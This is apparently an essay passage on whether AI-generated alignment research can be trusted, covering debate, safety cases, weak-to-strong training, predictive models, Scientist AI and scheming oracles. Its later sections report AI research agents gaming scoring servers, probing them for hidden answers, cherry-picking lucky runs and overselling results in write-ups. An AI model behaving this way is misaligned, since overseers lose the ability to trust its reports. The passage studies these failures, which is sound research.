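This may be tolerable in mathematics, because a false objection to a correct solution can usually be checked. The effect on a report on honesty is less clear, since a critic can always object that the evidence is insufficient. Kenton and colleagues didn't test such questions or use human judges.

### A safety case for an AI researcher trained by debate

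A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy of the system is an oracle that discusses ideas and plans with researchers and can't run code. Another copy is an agent in a sealed data centre. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

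The developer would have to establish four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A system that plays that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because debates and training continue on the real work.
4. Mistakes at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the system avoids some successful ways of debating to keep training from reinforcing them. For instance, it might never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

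For the second claim, the developer needs a form of debate that obfuscated arguments can't defeat. It also needs judges who share few enough mistakes, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts. In practice, a model trained to imitate human judges would decide most debates, and it would have to imitate them accurately. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a researcher's sense of which plan is promising may come from experience and be hard to defend step by step. A dishonest debater could use the same word with different meanings in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice.

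The last two claims depend on low stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions do little damage before the next round of training corrects them. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the remaining mistakes could be the worst possible ones, chosen by a hostile system. For extra protection, the developer debates the agent's final paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time, though this won't catch a mistake that the judges make every time.

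Their detailed argument covers only the agent. The oracle needs a separate argument, because it could persuade or blackmail researchers, give them bad advice, or make them depend on it so much that their own work got worse. The stakes are plausibly low when researchers ask an oracle which of two experiments to run first, but not when a developer asks whether the evidence is enough to deploy a model and acts on the answer, since one wrong answer could cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines, and they published the sketch partly to identify the missing research.

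Critics of such sketches also question how people use them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers have mostly treated it as a justification to write once the system exists. The criticism seems fair as a warning to developers, though a sketch written years before the system could also help with planning.

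### Judgements that splitting doesn't remove

In the example debate, Alice and Bob ended up disagreeing about a log, which the judge could open. Bob could instead have objected that tests on short jobs are weak evidence of how a model behaves on long ones. If Alice replied that the evidence was strong enough, the judge couldn't settle the disagreement by opening a file.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that splitting a question into smaller ones will still leave some questions of this kind. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a model with a planted fault reveals about whether a new model is scheming. Most existing methods assume that one person can answer every part clearly and correctly. Even when each part has a good answer, combining the answers is a separate problem if their uncertainties overlap.

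Splitting still helps as long as people judge the parts better than they would judge the whole, and researchers could test whether they do. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest improving the judges directly, by choosing and training them carefully or having them deliberate in a structured way, but doubt this will be enough.

Carlsmith has a different worry, about how large a gap these methods can bridge. He finds it hard to see how they could help average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, to judge new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. In theory, a debate could do this by narrowing a dispute to one simple step of logic. Irving and colleagues describe a judge who knows no advanced mathematics and has to decide whether a conclusion about "free functors" follows from three statements about "left adjoints" and "forgetful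 functors". The judge might see that it does without knowing what any of the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. The unease is justified, because someone who understands none of the terms could easily miss a hidden flaw, and a debate thousands of steps deep would contain many places to miss one.

The reply is that an alignment oracle doesn't require anything so extreme. Carlsmith's target is only expert-level research, and the developer can hire experts to judge it. Their task would be like a string theorist reading another string theorist's paper with an AI critic's help, which is demanding but ordinary work. Buhl and colleagues similarly limit their safety case to a system only slightly better than people. Carlsmith adds that a developer could first automate the experimental research that people judge well, and use it to test and improve methods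 such as debate before relying on them for conceptual questions.

This answers the string theory objection better than it answers Bowkis and colleagues. An expert judge closes the gap in knowledge between the laypeople and the physicists, but no expert has a record of being right about whether short tests predict a new model's behaviour on long jobs. It may also be hard to keep a system at the level of its judges. AI has already proved theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't, and a system could be far better than its judges at mathematics but no better at deciding which experiments matter. Its reports would then combine arguments the judges can't follow with judgements that nobody has shown to be trustworthy.

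## Trusting an answer because of how the oracle was trained

When people can't check a judgement, they often accept it because of what they know about its source. A patient may not follow a surgeon's reasoning but can find out how earlier patients did. Similarly, if no judge can fully check an oracle's report, a developer could ask what kind of training produced it.

Carlsmith distinguishes *output-focused* grading, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* grading, which examines whatever produced it. An output-focused grader of a string theory textbook would read it and try to follow its claims, while a process-focused grader would look into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

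Most real judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a police investigator listens to a suspect, Bob, explain where he was on the night of a murder. The investigator believes Bob's detailed, consistent story partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a false one that good, though he could if he were a superintelligence.

For example, suppose the investigator starts out thinking Bob is 50% likely to be honest, and an honest suspect would tell such a good story 80% of the time. If a liar would manage it only 10% of the time, the story raises the probability that Bob is honest to about 89%. If a liar would also manage it 80% of the time, the story is no evidence of honesty, and the probability stays at 50%.

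A judge who finds no flaw in the forty pages on honesty is in the same position as the investigator. Finding no flaw is good evidence that the method is sound if the oracle would have struggled to make a broken method look sound. An oracle trained on approval might do that easily. People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague was trying to get things right, but Carlsmith points out that this kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI.

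### Grading how the oracle investigates

The safety researcher Joshua Clymer wants to train an oracle to investigate well, so that people can trust conclusions they couldn't have reached themselves. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) starts from a worry Clymer calls "garbage-in, garbage-out". If people have poor ideas about alignment and grade an AI by them, it will repeat those ideas.

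His answer is "training for truth-seeking". The AI should learn to improve its beliefs as well as the best human researchers can, and to report its findings as faithfully as top experts do. It would work roughly like this:

1. Developers pick research questions on which the judges have no strong opinions. Clymer would ask how student-loan policies will affect university enrolment, but not whether guns should be legal.
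2. Judges grade the way the AI investigates, such as how it responds to new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties.
3. Developers train several AIs under slightly different conditions, to reduce the influence of the judges' biases.
4. When the developers face a question like "Should we deploy this model?", they put it to the whole group. The AIs do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and return a combined answer.

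Judges therefore only have to recognise when the AI does something that should improve its opinions. They don't need to hold the right opinions themselves at the start. Clymer compares them to the sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone but don't place it on the target.

But an AI can also learn to fake good investigation. If judges reward a list of uncertainties, the oracle may write impressive lists and still conclude whatever the reader wants to hear. Clymer accepts this, saying that the AI's task in training amounts to making its reasoning look reasonable to people, and that flattery fits that task.

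Clymer's proposal has two conditions. The AI must not be "egregiously misaligned" to begin with, meaning that it mostly does its work in earnest, as most employees do. It must also stay that way as the research gets harder, perhaps because several AIs monitor one another and correct or report any problems. Clymer argues that the developer is no worse off if the AIs flatter people no more than the researchers they replace did.

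A critic in the comments objected that this leaves out cases between earnest work and deliberate deception, such as an AI with no settled goals, or one whose goals change with its surroundings. The critic added that training makes any AI *look* earnest. Clymer replied that people are like this too, and that their institutions often correct themselves over time. The critic answered that most groups of people asked to solve alignment would eventually drift into doing something else, and that we at least have long experience of how people drift. The critic's argument seems stronger, because the comparison with human researchers is only reassuring if AIs go wrong in ways that people would recognise.

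### A test on results the oracle hasn't seen

Clymer also proposes a test, which he doesn't report having run. Developers would withhold everything written after 2020 from the training data, then check whether the AI makes better forecasts than people do and whether it discovers the main results published since then in major fields. For alignment, they would withhold the research from 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the AI could rediscover, such as the finding that training on insecure code makes models misbehave elsewhere.

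This would be a good test, because the answers already exist and persuasive writing can't change them. It would also be expensive, because the developer needs a separate model that has never seen the later work but is still good enough at research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test with weaker models whose training data ends earlier, which leaves more finished research to test them on.

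The test is better at measuring what an AI can discover than how far to trust its reports. If the AI reports 50 findings and 15 match the withheld research, the other 35 might be false, or they might be true results that nobody has found yet, and someone would have to check them one by one. The findings with a clear answer to match would also come mostly from experiments, because nobody has an agreed list of the right answers to conceptual questions from those years.

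### Learning from a weaker teacher

Clymer's approach depends on *generalisation*, which here means that behaviour learned on questions people can grade carries over to questions they can't. Researchers study one form of it by letting a weak AI model play the part of the human judge. This is *weak-to-strong* training:

1. A weak model answers a set of questions, and gets some of them wrong.
2. A stronger model trains on those answers, mistakes included.
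3. Researchers test the stronger model against the true answers, which they have kept back.

A common score is the *performance gap recovered*. If the weak model's accuracy is $a_w$, the stronger model reaches $a_s$ after training on the weak model's answers, and it would reach $a_t$ after training on the true ones, the score is

$$\frac{a_s-a_w}{a_t-a_w}.$$

For example, if the weak model gets 60% right, and the stronger model gets 75% when trained on the weak model's answers and 90% when trained on the correct answers, the stronger model has recovered half of the gap.

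The student can do better than its teacher because it may already be able to answer the questions. The teacher's answers then only have to show it which task to do. If it learned to copy the teacher's mistakes exactly, it would score 60% and recover nothing. This is the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator again, in a setting where researchers can measure the result. (It is also the problem on which Anthropic's Claude agents beat two human researchers.)

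A human judge may be a worse teacher than a small model in one respect. A large model has read an enormous amount of human writing, so it could copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's. A good score with a small model as the teacher might therefore overstate what human judges would achieve.

### Measuring what carries over

Weak-to-strong experiments use questions with known answers, so the objection from Bowkis and colleagues still applies: a developer can't measure whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can grade. They suggest that researchers could either understand generalisation well enough to predict it or get better at grading the hard task itself, for example through assisted judging. If assisted judging worked well enough, the developer could also use it to train the oracle directly, though it might be cheaper to train on easier tasks and use assisted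 judging only to check whether the skill carried over.

Carlsmith had already described a way to gather evidence about this in 2025. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They train the AI on level 1 only and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect that an AI trained on levels 1 and 2 will do well at level 3. With enough automated experiments, researchers could repeat this across many subjects and kinds of training, and look for rules that predict when behaviour carries over.

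This partly answers the objection, because it measures carry-over between gradable levels, but the last step is still a prediction. Suppose a developer tries it in ten subjects where experts know the answers and the judges used in training don't, and good behaviour carries over in all ten. If alignment were an eleventh subject from the same pool, Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior opinion about the rate, would put the chance of another success at 11/12, or about 92%. But no experts know the answers to the hardest alignment questions, and how far that difference lowers the 92% is a matter of judgement.

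Failure would be easier to interpret than success. If honest behaviour broke down between levels 1 and 2, a developer would have little reason to expect it at level 3. So the experiments seem more useful for ruling out bad training methods than for showing that a good one is safe.

Carlsmith would add evidence from inside the model. If researchers could see what an AI was trying to do, they could tell whether it was doing its best even when they couldn't grade the result. Weaker tools could still help by ruling out certain kinds of deception. But an honest best effort can be wrong, so a developer would also need to know how good the oracle is at answering the question.

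### Writing what a particular researcher would write

A developer could also train an AI to imitate someone people already trust. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on the work of a top alignment researcher until its output is reliably as good and as safe as the researcher's. If the developer trusts the AI to act like that researcher on questions nobody can grade, they have an alignment MVP and can run many copies of it.

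Training then doesn't use the judge's verdict on an answer. People choose whom the AI imitates and test how closely it does so. For instance, they could withhold the researcher's last ten papers from training, ask the AI to write on the same questions, and see whether colleagues can tell which papers are real.

Published papers leave out most of the thinking that went into them, including the failed attempts. Carlsmith leaves open whether an AI could learn to work like a researcher from finished writing alone, and whether enough of that writing exists. Alignment is a young field with few experts, so there isn't much expert work to imitate.

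Clymer suggests that developers pick some of the most reasonable people from every ideological background, train AIs to predict what they would do, and let the AIs research and debate for a long time. To the extent that the AIs imitate these people faithfully, trusting them is at least as good as trusting the people. A commenter replied that anyone who could make imitations that faithful would have more or less solved alignment already. That may be an exaggeration, but the argument does depend almost entirely on the imitations being faithful. Faithful imitations would also share the blind spots of the people they imitate, just as a perfect imitation of a leading physicist in 1880 would have believed in the aether.

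### Asking a predictor for alignment research

After only its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, a language model already predicts what people write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how to get useful research from such a model by giving it the start of a document and letting it predict the rest. The contest entry on predicted forum posts used a similar idea but scored the oracle against posts that people later wrote.

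Hubinger and colleagues compare the training data to the view from a camera. The model learns how the world produces the text that the camera records. Given the beginning of a page, it infers what kind of world would contain that page and continues the text accordingly. The user can specify only what the camera shows, so they can give the model a page presented as a solution to alignment, but they can't stipulate that the solution is correct.

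Their small demonstrations with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, show how much the framing matters. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that unfortunately there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. A reader could not tell from the text whether this was the model's best attempt or just an imitation of such a report.

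A predictor can work perfectly and still give the wrong kind of answer:

- **It predicts fiction.** A page called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" might be an April Fools' joke. Adding more evidence to the prompt, such as detailed reviews and a reliable web address, makes this less likely.
- **It predicts the present.** Asked for research from 2050, the model may write what someone today would write if they were pretending. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 treated text from the future as fiction. Training on text in order of date might help.
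- **It predicts a prompt.** The model may decide that it is reading someone's request to an AI, and continue by making the request longer.
- **It predicts itself.** If the model concludes that it wrote the page, anything it writes next is a correct prediction.

These failures make the model less useful, but Hubinger and colleagues don't consider them likely to be disastrous. They expect developers to fix the last two anyway, because a model with those faults is of little use.

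### When the likely author is another AI

They worry more that the model will predict the output of a different AI, possibly a hostile one. In one of their samples, GPT-3.5 ended a bland essay about the future of AI by saying that an AI had written it. The problem gets worse as the requested text gets better. For example, they note that a record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have come from two great human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a machine by 2022. Since November 2026, a model asked for the proof of a famous conjecture would have good reason to predict an AI author too.

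The danger depends on how unlikely the requested text is. Let $m$ be the probability, according to the model, that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would produce the text. Let $h$ be the probability that people would produce it if there were no such system. Given that the text exists, the probability that it came from the hostile system is

$$\frac{m}{m+(1-m)h}.$$

With $m$ at 1%, a text that people had a 10% chance of writing has about a 9% chance of being hostile. If people had only a 0.1% chance of writing it, that chance rises to 91%. These numbers are invented, and a hostile system might not want to write alignment research, but the example shows why it is dangerous to ask for "a complete solution to alignment, published next year". Even a rough guess at what a hostile system would write could manipulate a reader, even if the predictor itself is neither superintelligent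 nor hostile.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a human author more likely. The prompt could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips but alignment researchers have carried on working. This lowers the chance that someone builds a hostile AI later, but not the chance that one exists already. Developers could also split the research into many small, plausible pieces and predict each separately. But if each prediction independently had a 1% chance of imitating a hostile AI, they should expect about one in every hundred to do so. They also can't feed one prediction into the next as if it were finished work, because a year's research that appears overnight is a sign of a powerful AI.

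The remaining option is to ask the oracle for less. Hubinger and colleagues think careful prompting is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from a language model, but that it can't safely go far beyond what people might produce. An alignment oracle might not need to, because a thousand good research papers of the kind people already write would be very valuable. But people would have to read those papers as critically as they would a colleague's, and someone would have to write the prompts more carefully than most users do.

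The approach also assumes that the model is a predictor. This is more doubtful for the assistants people use in 2026, which have had a lot of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Hubinger and colleagues thought some models might still behave as predictors after further training, but were unsure whether viewing them as predictors is the best way to understand RLHF.

### An oracle that reports probabilities

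The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects both to training a model on human approval and to training it to imitate people. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), he writes that training on approval gives a model the vague goal of pleasing its judges, whom it can flatter or deceive. A model trained to imitate people reproduces the patterns in their writing, and may pick up their goals as well.

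*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and could help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety. The basic design answers a question with a probability. The developer could ask how likely the method in the honesty report is to work, and get a number such as 40% instead of a long report.

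Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it should work:

1. A first program rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. If a paper reports that a test detects lying, the data records that these people claimed this on that date. Only things like direct measurements, program runs and proofs count as facts.
2. The predictor learns to explain the data. For every recorded claim "A wrote $x$", one of the possible explanations it must consider is that $x$ is true. Others might be that A was mistaken or wanted funding.
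3. Given a question $y$ and some background $x$, the predictor returns $Q(y \mid x)$. This should approximate the *Bayesian posterior*, which is the probability that follows from a starting set of beliefs and all the data.
4. A separate layer of ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. It withholds the answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would add too much risk of harm.

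Suppose the predictor starts with a 30% probability that the method works. A working method would get a favourable paper 90% of the time and a broken one 60% of the time. One favourable paper then raises the probability to 39%. Ten independent papers raise it to 96%, but if all ten repeat a single finding, it should stay at 39%. An ideal predictor would keep track of this, which is exactly where a judge who treats related papers as independent goes wrong. (The numbers are invented, and whether a trained model would get such a case right is an empirical question.)

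The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Scientist AI learns from a fixed dataset, and the effects of its answers never enter its current round of training. It may predict that an answer would persuade someone, but the training doesn't reward it for persuading them.

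This removes the judge's grades altogether. People instead decide what counts as a fact, choose the starting beliefs, and check whether the probabilities are accurate. If the predictor gives 200 statements a 90% probability each, about 180 should turn out true, and far fewer would suggest overconfidence. People can only check this for statements whose truth they eventually learn, so trusting the predictor's other probabilities again depends on generalisation.

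Someone also has to turn vague questions into statements that are true or false. The answer to "Is this evidence enough to deploy the model?" depends on how much risk is acceptable. "This model will deceive its users about its goals within a year of release" is closer to a true-or-false statement, though people would still have to agree on what counts as the model's goals. If the predictor gives that statement a 20% probability, the developer still has to decide what to do, but knowing the probability is more useful than having a persuasive report that leaves it out.

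### The argument that it would be safe

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main result is

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

To define $R$, they take all the predictors that training might start from and group them by how well each fits the data. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

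They expect $R$ to be tiny because a large disaster would require many wrong answers that fit together, such as a long series of underestimated risks, and few predictors would make that particular set of mistakes by chance. They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in the training rewards those mistakes.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper gives reasons to expect that they are, but no measurements. The assumption that $C$ is small looks weaker. Good predictors are also extremely rare among untrained networks, and training finds them because it rewards good predictions. If the best predictors tended to develop goals of their own during training, training could make dangerous ones much more common without rewarding danger. Bengio and colleagues include such accidental associations in $C$ and argue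 that they should stay limited.

Their guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power. They specify what the program that separates facts from claims must do but don't provide a finished one. They also only partly solve the problem of extracting a model's knowledge. The predictor has to put the reasons behind its slower, more careful answers into words, which people can inspect, but some of its knowledge might be in a form that can't be put into words.

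LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build the system. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating the system's core parts. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system will first serve as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's action and blocks the action if that risk is too high. Giving probabilities for open questions in alignment research will probably come later. Those probabilities look harder to test than the guardrail's estimates, because people can often find out whether an action did harm.

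### If the oracle is scheming

All of these approaches assume the system isn't scheming. A schemer could withhold or sabotage good research, so good behaviour on the questions people can grade would be poor evidence about its behaviour on the others. Carlsmith says his test with difficulty levels doesn't work on schemers, and Clymer calls serious misalignment the main weakness of his proposal. Hubinger and colleagues need a real predictor, not a deceptive agent imitating one. They think the first stage of training is relatively unlikely to produce such an agent, and hope that tools for inspecting models can determine whether it has. Bengio and colleagues try to show that their training would rarely produce a dangerous system, but until someone can estimate $C$ and $R$, a developer has to take much of this on trust.

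Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing models were quite unlikely to be scheming. He found it plausible that the first models able to do expert alignment research wouldn't scheme either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled the models of the time. Research made up of short, limited tasks may not require an AI with long-term goals. If these first models schemed by default, developers would have to detect and prevent it. As a last resort, which Carlsmith considers very dangerous, they could use a suspect system only for work that people can check thoroughly enough to catch sabotage. That restriction would rule out most of the questions for which a developer needs to trust the training.

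It also makes the question about honesty circular, because a developer can't rely on the oracle's answer to "How can we tell whether our next model is honest?" without first knowing whether the oracle is honest. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine deals with this by starting from a system that isn't scheming and using each system to help assess a slightly more capable successor. People still have to establish that the first system isn't scheming, and they can't rely on its answers to do so.

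## What happened when AI did research and people checked it

In the first step of that plan, which has already begun, AI agents run alignment experiments and people interpret the results. So far, the agents have done best where a machine could score their work, and several impressive results shrank when someone tested them a second way.

### Nine Claudes and one score

In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's faulty answers. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The weak model had half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strong one had four billion. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account.

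Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it could invent methods, train models and study the results. The agents shared their findings on a forum. The researchers had removed the right answers from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a separate server for scoring. The server returned the performance gap recovered, where a score of 1 means the method worked as well as training on the right answers.

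Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid human researchers, that would buy 120 hours, roughly what two people work in seven days, so the agents' higher score wasn't just due to a bigger budget. But the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions as often as they liked.

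The score partly held up when the researchers applied two of the best methods to mathematics and coding tasks, changing the settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the better method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at code.

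Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the software Anthropic uses to train its own products. The gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. (The announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it had scored 0.78.) They suspect the cause was their simple set-up, but one trial isn't enough to tell. So far, the 0.97 result covers only two small models and one kind of question.

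### Points the agents hadn't earned

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right. It told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On code, the strong model had to predict whether a program worked. Agents wrote tests and ran the program instead.
- Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. If ten runs of an unchanged method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of them will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is.
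- Agents extracted right answers from the server. An agent can change one prediction, leave the others alone and see whether the score goes up. They did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Capping submissions worked only when the cap was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. People caught and disqualified the cheating entries.

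A second test wouldn't always have caught the cheating. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder or unfamiliar questions that the researchers had set aside, so someone had to look at how the methods worked. Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works. It counted as cheating here only because the coding task stood in for questions that nobody can test, and nobody could tell that from the score.

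This was still the easy case. Right answers existed, and each training run took less than two hours, so a bad idea wasted little time. The score measured how well a method worked, so people only had to judge whether the agent had earned it honestly and whether the result would carry over to other settings. If an agent had proposed a new definition of honesty instead, there would have been no score to judge it by.

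Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. This gives some support to the view that alignment research is easier to check than to produce. But they give no measured times, and every method they checked came with a score.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In the August follow-up by Chen and colleagues, the agents worked on ten known alignment failures. Teams of five agents, all Claude Opus 4.8, spent up to 48 hours on each failure, trying to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The grading was harder to game than before because the researchers kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents, and an automated auditor invented new conversations to provoke the failure.

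These grades held up better than April's. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and results improved on nearly all the audits. Using several benchmarks probably helped, since optimising for only one didn't produce a fix that generalised.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on at least one of the failures, contributed 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for the work. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the ideas covered. But the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

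The experiment closest to a developer's real problem used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, so it wasn't a fresh test. Anthropic also says that nobody checked whether the study's gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

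A judge who approves runs one at a time can miss a pattern across them, even if each check is sound. The agents' methods had to preserve the model's general abilities, and a method failed only if a test showed a clear drop. The score for following precise instructions fell in all ten main runs, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Every method passed because each drop was small enough to be chance, given the number of test questions. But if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, though some of the runs started from the same model and so weren't fully independent.

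### Papers graded by people who knew the question

Most research questions don't come with benchmarks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings. The researchers gave an agent the central question of each paper. The paper's authors, who had spent months on that question, then reviewed the agent's answer as if for the conference.

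The question that bears on alignment came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who had asked whether one can break a model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. They did the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. The judges gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

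The agents' main problem was judgement. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who judged that agent's paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

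The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the same flaws as the human judges. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

This is mildly encouraging for judges who want help from an AI critic. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. The AI reviewers were also too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human judges rejected outright.

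The human grades have weaknesses too. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are a very small sample, and some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Still, the verdicts are probably right, because a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, and both original papers broke the conference's page limit.

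These verdicts were also easy to reach, because nobody had trained the agents on the judges' approval and the papers were dense, heavily hedged and unconvincing. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the lead agent caught every case. An oracle that had learned what its judges like would be harder for them to judge.

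Ordinary peer review is a weaker test. A few AI-written papers have passed it, including one of three by the AI Scientist-v2 system that were submitted to a conference workshop in 2025. All three results were public, but Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could submit many papers and report only the successes. If each bad paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of twenty is accepted is 64%.

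### Write-ups that left out the reruns

The research group Epoch AI gave its agents a number to beat and also read their writing closely. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agent had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had no internet access.

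Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains from tricks outside the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Fable 5's and Sol's write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make the method look good, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that had very little effect, and barely credited the earlier work behind them.

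Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue. This is a realistic problem for a judge, who could check every sentence and still come away with the wrong idea. The researchers found the truth in the transcripts and training runs, and concluded that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully.

Epoch's agents oversold their work, while those of Kirgis and colleagues didn't. One possible reason is that Epoch's agents had a target score, which luck could help them reach, while the others could satisfy their instructions with a paper that reported a failure. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks also differed.

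A larger check suggests the problem is common. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), scientists found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers. Only three of the nine agents tested produced a paper that passed the integrity review, and no paper met all the scientists' criteria.

Newer models do better, though Epoch's test can't show by how much. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it had evidently learned about the published method in training and used it without credit. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's everyday work instead, and gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 an average score of 65%.

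Agents that can't finish a good project alone may still greatly help people who can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably explained most of the increase.

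### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

An oracle would often give its judge untested ideas. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford asked experts to rate untested ideas for research on language models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The raters judged the AI's ideas to be more novel than those written by human experts.

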